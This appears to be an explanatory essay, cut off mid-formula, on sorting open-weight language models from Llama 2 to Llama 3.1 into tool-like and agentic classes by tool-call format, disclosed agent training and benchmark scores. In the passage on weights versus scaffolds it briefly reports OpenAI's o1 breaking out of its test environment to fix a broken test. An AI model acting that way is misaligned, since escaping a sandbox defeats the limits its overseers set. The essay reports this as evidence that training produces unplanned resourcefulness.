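# Sorting the open-weight models of 2023–2026 into tool-like and agentic classes

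## What is being sorted, and by which signs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download and run, whatever its licence. Since 2023, Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have published the weights of large language models, usually in several versions at once. Each published set of weights is called a release, or checkpoint. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, for example, is a separate release from the version of the same model that was not trained to follow instructions. A company can alter or switch off a model it offers only through its own servers, but it cannot do either to copies of a release that people have already downloaded.

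This permanence is a problem for proposals to permit AI that works as a tool and restrict AI that acts as an agent. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, makes such a proposal. Aguirre's permitted class, "Tool AI", includes an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but narrow, and a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. He would bar systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure. He also calls for strong restrictions on public release, since users can remove the safeguards from an open model.

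Restrictions on release come too late for weights that are already on thousands of hard drives. To treat those weights differently as tools or agents, an authority would need a rule that assigns each named release to a class, on grounds that a hosting site or a company's lawyers could check. It would also have to decide how much to count what a release could be modified to do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that US lawmakers Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, defines banned systems to include any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across many tasks. Anyone who holds the weights can try to modify them. The summary does not distinguish tools from agents, and the bill has not become law.

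A tool-like release answers when asked, and its developer did not make it to carry out multi-step tasks. An agentic release is one whose developer made it to pursue a task over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. "Tool-like" does not mean "able to use tools"; the releases that use tools best are mostly agentic. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is near the tool-like extreme and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025) is near the agentic one, and most of the releases that are hard to classify fall between them.

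### Tools and agents since 2012

The contrast between tools and agents entered the debate on AI risk when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute took for granted that a very intelligent machine would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user is free to drive it, ask for another or ignore it.

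Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The tool then summarises that calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from what follows it can choose either ending, so "tool mode" was in effect a setting that practically all software then had. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

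Some of Karnofsky's correspondents replied that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Those measures work only if those enforcing them can recognize an agent.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AI is an unstable arrangement for two reasons. The first is economic. People are slow, so if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast, and the owner has a standing reason to remove the overseer. The second is that acting helps thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside software to consult will learn and infer better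 than one that cannot. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough data to learn when to do so, it ought to do at least as well as the corresponding tool.

The most telling point for language models in Gwern's essay is a parenthetical remark that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Karnofsky's separable second step is hard to find in such a model because it only outputs text, and the same line can be advice to a reader or a command to a computer, depending on what receives it.

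Later writers mostly gave up the two-way division. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system has or lacks. They list four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
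- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if designed for a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

They use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does these steps itself.

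*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) measures degrees of agency on scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, scores 2, 2, 3 and 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. A chatbot that most people would call a tool is therefore one step below an early agent on three scales and level with it on the fourth. Such scales describe systems better than two classes do, but a rule with consequences needs a cutoff, and the literature offers no agreed one. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which collects the attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works, finds that different authors still list different attributes.

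### Weights or system

Karnofsky was writing about complete programs. A language model in use has two parts, the weights and the scaffold, which is the software that executes the model's tool calls and feeds back the results. If agency belongs to the scaffold, it is a mistake to sort the weights by agency.

There is a good case that agency belongs to the whole system, not just the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and the tools attached to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and operating environment. Test results also support this. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified*, a test of software repair, records a major upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February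 2026. When Epoch AI reran key models after the upgrade, the same models scored significantly better.

History also supports this side. According to *How LLMs are trained for function calling*, an essay on the development of tool use, the programmer Nat Friedman's natbot let a language model with no special training control a web browser by giving it only a written list of commands, such as one for clicking on a link. The software library LangChain offered a general version of this method the month ChatGPT appeared.

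Those who place agency in the weights can answer that the scaffold contributes very little of the skill. The basic loop fits in about ten lines of code, and a weak model running in it gets lost after a few steps on a job that a strong model finishes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents, whether or not anyone intended it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that training can produce resourcefulness nobody specified. It is weaker evidence that the resourcefulness would amount to agency without a scaffold, because o1 was working inside one that let it run commands.

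It makes sense to sort open-weight releases by what their developers put into the weights, because everyone who downloads a release gets the same weights but chooses a scaffold afterwards. Scaffolds are plentiful and easy to swap, so the label "tool-like" is no guarantee about the systems that other people may build on a model.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model can act only by producing text or, in some cases, images or sound. A tool call is structured output requesting that the surrounding software run a function, search or program. *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, uses the example of an assistant for cinema listings. One of its functions searches for films by title and returns an identifier for each. Another takes a film's identifier and a postal code and returns showtimes. Suppose a user gives a postal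 code and asks when *Star Wars* is on.

1. **Request.** The scaffold sends the model a single text, which contains a description of every available function, with its arguments, and then the user's question.
2. **Call.** The model generates a call to the search function with "Star Wars" as the title, in a format that sets the call apart from ordinary prose.
3. **Execution.** The scaffold recognises the format, reads off the function's name and arguments, and runs the search.
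4. **Result.** The scaffold adds the search results to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. **Next action.** The model, which now has the film's identifier before it, generates a call for showtimes. The scaffold runs that too, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no call in it, which the scaffold shows to the user as the answer.

A trajectory is the ordered record of the whole attempt, including the model's actions and the environment's responses. The showtimes call matters because the model did not have the identifier at the outset and had to use the result of one action to choose another. A model that can write a correct call but cannot use the result sensibly has learned only step 2. If a command line and a file editor replace the cinema functions, a model can program for an hour using the same five steps.

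### Where agent training can enter

Developers build a language model in stages, and nearly every stage can contribute to tool use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The pretraining data usually includes a lot of program code, so the model has already learned from many examples of function names and arguments.

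In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example outputs, which can be ordinary conversations, single tool calls or entire trajectories. For trajectories, developers typically leave the tools' responses out of the error that training reduces, so that the model learns to make the calls but not to predict what a search engine will return. Lambert says this training teaches formatting and tool selection, and is often sufficient for the foundation of the skill. A further step, preference optimisation, compares better and worse trajectories and can improve the model's judgement about when to call a tool and when to just answer.

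In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it according to a reward. In multi-step tool use, the model alternates between taking actions and receiving observations until the attempt ends. A grader or an automatic check assigns a reward only after that, for instance by testing whether the booking exists or the program runs. Imitation trains a model on examples of competent attempts, while RL rewards any approach that worked, including those that no example contained, which is one reason to keep the two apart when sorting.

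Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, is more a source of examples than a separate training stage. Training on the stronger model's trajectories counts as agent training, even if the smaller model never uses a live tool, but training on worked answers to mathematics problems does not. If a developer reports only that a model "was distilled" from a larger one, readers can't tell whether it received agent training.

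Agent training is supervised or reinforcement training on multi-step tasks in which tool results go back to the model. Much training for tool use doesn't meet this definition. *How LLMs are trained for function calling* describes the method behind NexusRaven, a 2023 model. Its makers took functions from a large body of code and had a language model write a description of each one and a question that would require it. They then added similar functions as decoys and fine-tuned on the result. This teaches a model to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. The makers of the later xLAM 2 models generated whole conversations with several tool calls in each, and those models did well on multi-turn tests. Both groups trained for "function calling", so the phrase is weak evidence of whether a model had agent training.

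### Three working rules

There is no accepted scheme for sorting open-weight releases into these two classes. The three working rules below each use a different kind of fact to identify an agentic release.

| Rule | A release is agentic if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface rule | its developer trained it on a documented tool-call format | Model card or usage documentation |
| Training rule | its developer discloses agent training; the broad form accepts supervised fine-tuning, the narrow form requires RL | Technical report |
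| Performance rule | it solves at least 50% of SWE-bench Verified in a multi-step scaffold | Test result, with the scaffold named |

The interface rule is the easiest to apply, because a model card, the page a developer publishes alongside the weights, commonly shows how to present functions to the model. However, the card may describe a format without stating that the model was trained on it. The rule also counts as agentic every release that has learned to make one function call at a time, which is a low bar for the term.

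The training rule comes closest to the definition of an agentic release, since it concerns what the developer built the model to do. It depends on a technical report, a paper in which some developers explain how they trained a model, so it cannot identify an agentic release if the developer publishes nothing about agent training.

The performance rule classifies a model by its score on a test that someone has run, in a scaffold that lets the model take many steps, regardless of how the developer describes it. The 50% line is arbitrary and serves only as an illustration. A model could also be a capable agent in customer service but fail at software repair.

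A release is borderline when the rules classify it differently or when one of them gives no definite answer. Nearly all the missing answers involve releases that may have had no agent training, because one clear sentence in a technical report can establish such training, but the lack of one can't rule it out. *How LLMs are trained for function calling* found that many model papers give no details of their methods for tool use, or only hints. To classify a release as definitely "tool-like" under the training rule, we would need the developer to state that no stage of training included multi-step tool tasks, even in data generated by other models, or we would need training data complete and open enough for outsiders to search. Most releases whose documents don't mention agent training should therefore be entered as "no agent training disclosed", which describes only the documents.

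The performance rule has a milder form of the same problem. A low score shows only that a release failed in one scaffold under one set of limits, and a better scaffold might raise the score. A release should count as tool-like only if it scores far below the line in a scaffold where other models of similar size score well above it. The rule can't be used to classify a release that nobody has tested.

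### The tests

The simplest tests check whether a model, given a question and some function descriptions, can make a single call that names the right function with the right arguments in a valid format. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is the usual reference, but its scoring has changed repeatedly. In its fourth version, multi-turn tasks contributed 30% of the total, so an overall score can mix single-call and multi-turn skills. Only the single-call categories are relevant to the interface rule.

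τ-bench, from 2024, tests customer service. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the model under test has to hold the conversation, follow a written company policy and use functions that read and change a database. The grading depends largely on whether the database ends in the right state. Its successor of 2025, τ²-bench, adds technical support for telephones, where the simulated customer has tools too and the model must talk the customer through using them.

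The makers of τ-bench also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. If a model solves a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = p^k, and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p* = 0.8, its pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) is 99.8% and its pass^4 (success in all four) is 41%. The same model looks nearly perfect or rather unreliable depending on the measure, and the lower number is more relevant for a system that changes customers' bookings.

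SWE-bench Verified, the test behind the performance rule, consists of 500 real faults and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the written report of an issue and the project's files from before the repair, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The model is not shown the tests that decide the result. Some of these tests failed on the old code and others passed, and all must pass after the change. Epoch AI runs a subset of 484 problems in a simple loop, where the model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the output before taking the next. It also cuts off the network and deletes the later history of each project so the model cannot look up the human solution.

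OpenAI published the Verified set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and withdrew its support 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, had serious flaws. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair under any other name fails. The flawed problems make up 16% of the full set, which is already more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated.

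OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each could reproduce a human-written fix or details of the problem statement. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases.

Faulty tests hold down the scores of the strongest models. Even if all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a model could still reach about 84%, so faulty tests hardly explain why a release scores below 50%. Memorised answers are a greater worry, because they can lift a release over the 50% line without the skill that the line is supposed to indicate. OpenAI probed no open-weight models, but the developers of those models can train on the same public code. SWE-bench Verified scores are still useful for comparing a release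 with others of its time when the scaffolds were similar. They are a poor measure of what a model released in late 2026 can do, and such a model may lack a score only because its developer followed OpenAI's advice.

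## 2023: Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B

The main open-weight releases of 2023 were chatbots from Meta and the French company Mistral AI, and neither company gave them a tool-call format. By most signs they are the easiest releases to sort, though the Llama 2 paper contains the first evidence against sorting by format.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Context length | Training after pretraining |
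|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 7, 13 or 70 billion | 4,096 tokens | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL from human preferences |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Autumn 2023 | 7 billion | 8,192 tokens | Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | December 2023 | 7 billion | about 32,000 tokens | Instruction fine-tuning |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | December 2023 | 47 billion, of which 13 billion work on any one token | 32,768 tokens | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation |

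A model's context length is the most text it can work with at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). It matters for agents because the function descriptions, calls and results all have to fit inside it. Llama 2-Chat's context length is 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

### What the developers trained them to do

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's training in detail. Meta published a base model and a Chat version at each of three sizes. It held back a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test that model for unsafe behaviour.

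Meta began the supervised stage with public instruction data, then switched to 27,540 examples from paid annotators after finding that fewer but higher-quality examples worked better than millions of mediocre ones. Each example paired a prompt with a written answer. One prompt was a request for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements.

RL from human preferences came next. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns, and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). In its basic form, training minimises

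L = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *y*₁ is the answer the annotator preferred, *y*₂ is the other one, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above its rival's.

Meta then improved the chat model in five rounds. In the earlier rounds, the 70-billion-parameter model produced several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the best ones. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers, a form of distillation. Later, Meta added proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL algorithm that updates the model using the scores of answers it generates during training.

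All of this is RL, and much of it covers multi-turn conversations, but it is not agent training. The reward depended on which answer people would prefer, no program ran, and the model received no tool results. Sorting releases by searching their papers for "reinforcement learning" would therefore put Llama 2-Chat in the wrong class.

Meta did train Llama 2 for one kind of persistence. Early versions stopped following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns, so Meta built synthetic dialogues in which the instruction continued to apply. The resulting model could follow such an instruction for more than 20 turns. An agent also has to keep following its instructions, but the ones Meta used concerned hobbies, languages and famous people and gave the model no task to complete.

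Mistral AI disclosed much less. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Instruct version was fine-tuned on instruction datasets available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with no proprietary data. The paper calls the result "a simple and preliminary demonstration" that the base model is easy to adapt. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024), which used version 0.2 for conversation, reports that this version extended the context to about 32,000 tokens.

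Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains eight blocks, and a small router network selects two of them for every token, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe training the Instruct version on an instruction dataset and then on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. In late December 2023, the Instruct version scored 1,121 on a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, against 1,117 for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,077 for the largest Llama 2-Chat.

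### The interface and training rules

All these releases are tool-like under the interface rule. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Llama 2-Chat's prompt format, which has tags around the user's instruction and the system message, plus markers for the beginning and end of a sequence. The format has no place for function descriptions, calls or results, so people who wanted tool use made up their own conventions. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Llama2 tools instruction wierd reponse*, a user devised a one-line syntax for commands such as clearing a display. The reply points out that Llama 2 "is not trained for tool use out-of-the-box". The papers on Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B describe no tool-call format either. Mistral AI added one to its 7B model only with v0.3, in 2024.

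Llama 2-Chat is one of the few models whose developers almost explicitly deny training it as an agent. Touvron and colleagues write that they never annotated tool use and that the model had never been trained to use tools. The pretraining data could still have included web text or code with records of programs calling other programs, but that is not agent training. Llama 2-Chat therefore counts as tool-like under both the broad and the narrow form of the training rule.

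The Mistral releases get the weaker entry, "no agent training disclosed". Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 was trained on public data, but neither its paper nor the Mixtral paper names the datasets used, so outsiders cannot search them for tool use.

### Early agent tests

The performance rule can't be applied as written to the tests of the time, because SWE-bench Verified did not exist until August 2024. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original set of 2,294 problems. In its experiments, the model had one attempt and no tools. A search program selected files that looked relevant, and the model had to write the whole repair in a single output. The smallest selection ran to about 13,000 tokens, more than three times Llama 2-Chat's context window.

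The researchers therefore used Code Llama, a family of models that Meta had built from Llama 2 with further training on code and a longer context. The unmodified models could not follow the instructions and typically returned placeholders or unrelated code. After fine-tuning on repairs from other projects, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions each solved 0.70% of the problems. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, solved only 1.96%, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of the test in 2023 more than the gap between open and closed models.

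*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is better evidence because it lets a model act, see the result and act again. It tested 27 models on 1,091 problems in eight environments, including a Linux command line, a database, a card game, a simulated household and a web shop. A typical problem takes between 5 and 50 turns. The overall score divides a model's result in each environment by the average result of all 27 models, then averages the eight ratios, so that easy environments don't dominate. A model that was average in every environment would score 1.

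OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 4.01 and Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 0.78. In the simulated household, where a typical job is to put a pan on the dining table, GPT-4 completed 78% of the tasks and the largest Llama 2-Chat completed 2%, or one task out of 50. The 13-billion-parameter version did about as well overall as the 70-billion one, which surprised the researchers. They repeated the experiments, got the same results and suspected that Meta had trained the larger model on too little text for its size.

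Across all models, some attempts failed for reasons other than poor planning. In the database environment, 53.3% of attempts ended because the model broke the required output format, and the test allowed no second try. In the household environment, 64.1% ended with an action that was not on the list of available ones. Training on a tool-call format might have prevented some of these errors. A low score on an agent test can therefore partly reflect a lack of such training, which the interface rule also detects, so the two rules are not fully independent.

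Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, tested single tool calls separately from longer tasks. They first asked models for one correct call to a described function. They then gave them 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that typically require several calls to several tools, with a limit of ten turns and no worked examples. In both tests, the models wrote actions in three formats: Python code, the structured data format JSON, and plain text in a fixed pattern. The table gives each model's best result across the three formats, alongside its AgentBench score.

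| Model | One correct call | Multi-tool tasks solved | AgentBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 28.8% | 2.4% | 0.34 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 38.1% | 0.0% | 0.77 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 37.6% | 11.0% | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 3.0% | 3.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 82.0% | 67.1% | 4.01 |

Llama 2-Chat 13B got more than a third of the single tool calls right but solved none of the multi-tool tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model got 37.6% of single calls right in plain text but only 14.3% in JSON. Wang and colleagues suspect that the closed models did well in JSON because their developers had trained them on it.

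Mixtral 8x7B is the hardest of the group to classify. Hugging Face's *Open-source LLMs as LangChain Agents* (2024) tested several models by giving them a search engine and a calculator, explaining in the prompt how to call these tools, and having GPT-4 grade the answers. Mixtral beat GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 was using the function-calling format that OpenAI had trained it on. The testers believed that Mixtral had received no such training. Llama 2 70B did surprisingly badly on the same questions.

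In one published attempt, Mixtral works out which of two Chinese cities is larger by searching for the population of Guiyang, then that of Tacheng, and comparing them. The second search does not depend on the result of the first, so this is easier than the cinema example. The test was also small, with only 20 questions from the arithmetic set. Mixtral failed 10% of the hardest questions because it formatted a tool's arguments incorrectly. The result suggests that Mixtral was not a poor agent on short tasks, but does not show how it would have done on long ones.

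A strict reading of the performance rule leaves all these releases unclassified, and therefore borderline, because the results above come from other tests. This is only a technicality for Llama 2-Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They failed nearly all multi-step tasks in scaffolds where GPT-4 did well, so the scaffolds did not cause the failures, and both models can safely be treated as tool-like for now. Mixtral can be classed as tool-like based on its documentation, but little performance evidence supports this. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 is in a similar position, since v0.1's scores may not apply to it.

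### Tool use without tool training

Touvron and colleagues report an unexpected finding that Llama 2-Chat could use tools without being trained to. Given only a description of the tools, the model identified their purposes and arguments and called several in sequence. The researchers concluded that tool use "can spontaneously emerge from alignment", the training that made the model follow instructions and human preferences.

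The Llama 2 paper's evidence for the sequence is one printed example. The example shows that the behaviour was possible, but the paper gives no success rate. It also does not compare the Chat model with the base model, which would be necessary to attribute the behaviour to alignment. Pretraining is another plausible source. Wang and colleagues attribute the open models' ability to write tool calls as Python to the large amount of code in their pretraining data.

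The paper also reports an experiment in which Llama 2-Chat could use a calculator. On three sets of arithmetic word problems, it solved 67.1%, 69.2% and 82.4%. Toolformer, an earlier model trained to call tools, solved 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%. The paper gives no score for Llama 2-Chat without the calculator, so the results don't show how much the calculator helped. Llama 2-Chat may simply have been better at arithmetic problems than Toolformer. The experiment also involved only one tool, so the scores don't measure how well the model could use tools in sequence.

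Meta's printed example of tool use was real but unusual. Other people also got Llama 2 to use tools. EasyLLM's *Llama 2 70B Agent/Tool use example*, a programming tutorial, gives the largest model a calculator and a few worked examples in the prompt. It describes tool use with open models as "incredibly hard" but now possible. The tutorial gives no success rate, but without worked examples, the same model solved at most nine of the 82 multi-tool tasks.

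Later research on untrained tool use gives partial support. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's newer Llama 3 models descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator, but no examples of their use. The models called the tools, sometimes correctly, but access to them often lowered accuracy. On trivia questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got 77.9% right when it reasoned without tools, 75.8% when it could make one round of tool requests and 54.8% when it could make several. On school mathematics, the corresponding figures were 66.9%, 64.2% and 53.1%.

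The 70-billion-parameter model also did worse on trivia with tools, but its mathematics score rose from 66.0% to 75.1%. These are Llama 3 results, so they apply to Llama 2 only by analogy. They suggest that a prompt is enough to produce tool calls, and that small models in particular are bad at deciding when a call will help. Google Research's *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, which compares several models with and without tools, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion even about prompts that include examples.

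A model without a tool-call format can therefore be more than a tool. Llama 2-Chat had no such format and no tool training, but it still chained tool calls when a prompt described the tools. It was tool-like in practice because it nearly always failed at longer tasks. That reason is less durable than a missing ability would be, because a developer can remove it just by training a more capable chat model. In a small test by Hugging Face, Mixtral, which had the same kind of chat training, overtook GPT-3.5 on short tool tasks within six months of Llama 2's release. The interface rule still puts Mixtral and Llama 2-Chat in the same class.

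## 2024: Llama 3, later Mistral models and Qwen2.5

Function calling, in which a chat model answers with a tool call in a set format, became a standard feature of open-weight releases during 2024. Llama 3, which Meta released in April, lacked it. By December, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba had published models with it, but only Meta had explained in any detail how it taught a model to use tools. The table covers the versions trained to follow instructions.

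| Release | Date in 2024 | Parameters | Tool-call format | Agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April | 8 or 70 billion | No | None disclosed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April | 141 billion, of which 39 billion work on any one token | Yes | None disclosed |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | May | 7 billion | Yes | None disclosed |
| Llama 3.1 | July | 8, 70 or 405 billion | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation |
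| Qwen2.5 | September | Seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion | Yes | None disclosed |
| Llama 3.3 | December | 70 billion | Yes | None disclosed |

### Version changes that cross the line

Mixtral 8x22B is a larger successor to Mixtral 8x7B with a context length of 64,000 tokens. Mistral AI's announcement of April 17, 2024, *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger*, describes it as "natively capable of function calling" and says this helps companies develop applications or modernise their software, but does not mention agents.

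The format appears in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1*. The model's vocabulary has special markers for the list of available functions, for calls and for results. Each call carries a nine-character identifier so the model can match each result to its call. Mistral AI does not describe the examples it used to train the model on this format.

Mistral AI's 7B model gained function calling in May with v0.3. The *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* lists only two other changes from v0.2, a larger vocabulary and a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The format in the *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* has tags around the user's instruction and nothing for tools. The base models differ even less, since the *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the newer one as v0.2 "with extended vocabulary". Whatever training put v0.3 on the agentic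 side of the interface rule therefore probably came after pretraining. Mistral AI discloses no agent training for either version, so the training rule does not separate them.

Even with v0.3, support for function calling depends on the provider, according to the listing *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3* (2024) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The weights are the same, but some providers run them in software that does not handle the function-calling format.

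Meta's models moved from the tool-like class to the agentic class between April and July. A table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists tool use as a feature of the Llama 3.1 Instruct models, but not of the Llama 3 Instruct models or the base models of either generation. The context length also grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

The release names are easy to confuse. Meta's report covers Llama 3.1 but calls it "Llama 3" for brevity, so someone who looks up Llama 3 in it will find tool-use scores that belong to a later release. A legal list that named "Llama 3" or "Mistral 7B" would include releases on both sides of the interface rule. Outside developers can also move a release across that boundary, as the chip company Groq did when it fine-tuned Llama 3 for tool use.

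### How Meta trained Llama 3.1 to use tools

Meta trained Llama 3.1 to use three built-in tools. Brave Search supplies recent or specific information from the web, a Python interpreter runs calculations and reads files the user uploads, and Wolfram Alpha solves math and science problems.

Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide for developers, shows one tool call in the format. The scaffold's opening instructions list the enabled tools, and the user asks for the solutions of *x*³ − 4*x*² + 6*x* − 24 = 0. The model writes a query to Wolfram Alpha and ends it with an "end of message" marker, which signals that a tool result should come next. The scaffold runs the query, adds the output under a role reserved for tools, and runs the model again. The model then states the three solutions and ends with an "end of turn" marker.

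The two markers indicate whether the scaffold should continue the loop. When the model calls a function that the developer has defined, it normally ends the call with "end of turn". It uses the other marker only if the developer has also switched on the code environment. By default, then, the format marks a call to a custom function as a finished response, though a scaffold can still return the result and run the model again.

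Meta began the tool-use training with synthetic data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, an earlier version of the model wrote questions that required a tool, such as questions about events after its training data ended, and then wrote suitable tool calls. Meta executed the calls, added the output to the text and had the model write a final answer. Meta removed about 30% of this dataset because the calls would not run or the format was wrong.

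For multi-step examples, Meta had the model generate requests that needed at least two tool calls, then write solutions that alternated between reasoning and tool calls. This pattern resembles ReAct, a 2022 method that prompts a model to reason between actions. The finished model can write a plan, call several tools in order and reason after each result.

Human annotators took over once this synthetic data had taught the model the basics. For ordinary chat, an annotator compared two complete answers. A conversation with tools can contain several messages from the model before the user gets an answer, so Meta collected preferences message by message. The annotator chose the better of two candidates for the next message, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from that message. Annotators could not rank or edit the tools' output.

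The tasks started with single questions and progressed to longer conversations, then to multi-step problems and data analysis. Some took more than three steps, and others included a tool call that didn't return a satisfactory result. The latter matter for agents because no plan made in advance can anticipate every bad result.

Meta also trained the model not to use tools unnecessarily, by adding easy questions that were answered without tools even though they were switched on. It varied the system prompts so that the model would use tools only when they were switched on.

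Meta used separate data to train Llama 3 to call functions it had never seen. It extracted real function calls and their definitions from The Stack, a large public collection of code, and had Llama 3 write a question to fit each call, a method similar to NexusRaven's. For longer conversations, several copies of Llama 3 with different roles generated the services, user requests, calls and responses. The tool results were simulated, but the model still received them as part of a sequence.

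Llama 3's coding data contained another loop of action and feedback. The model wrote solutions to about a million programming problems, and Meta checked them with automatic code checkers and tests. When a solution failed, the model received the faulty code and the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. SWE-bench Verified requires similar repairs, but to someone else's large project instead of the model's own short programs.

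Tool use made up a minority of the training data. It was grouped with reasoning in a category that accounted for 21.19% of the supervised examples and 5.89% of the preference comparisons. The supervised examples in that category averaged 3.1 turns. General English conversation made up more than half of the supervised examples and over four-fifths of the comparisons.

### Preference tuning and the narrow rule

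Llama 3.1 passes the broad form of the training rule because Meta fine-tuned it on multi-step tasks that included tool results. The narrow form requires RL, so its verdict depends on how Meta used the annotators' choices. Meta fed them into direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Mistral AI had used for Mixtral 8x7B. If *x* is the conversation so far, including any tool results, *y*₁ is the message that the annotator preferred and *y*₂ is the other one, DPO in its standard form minimises

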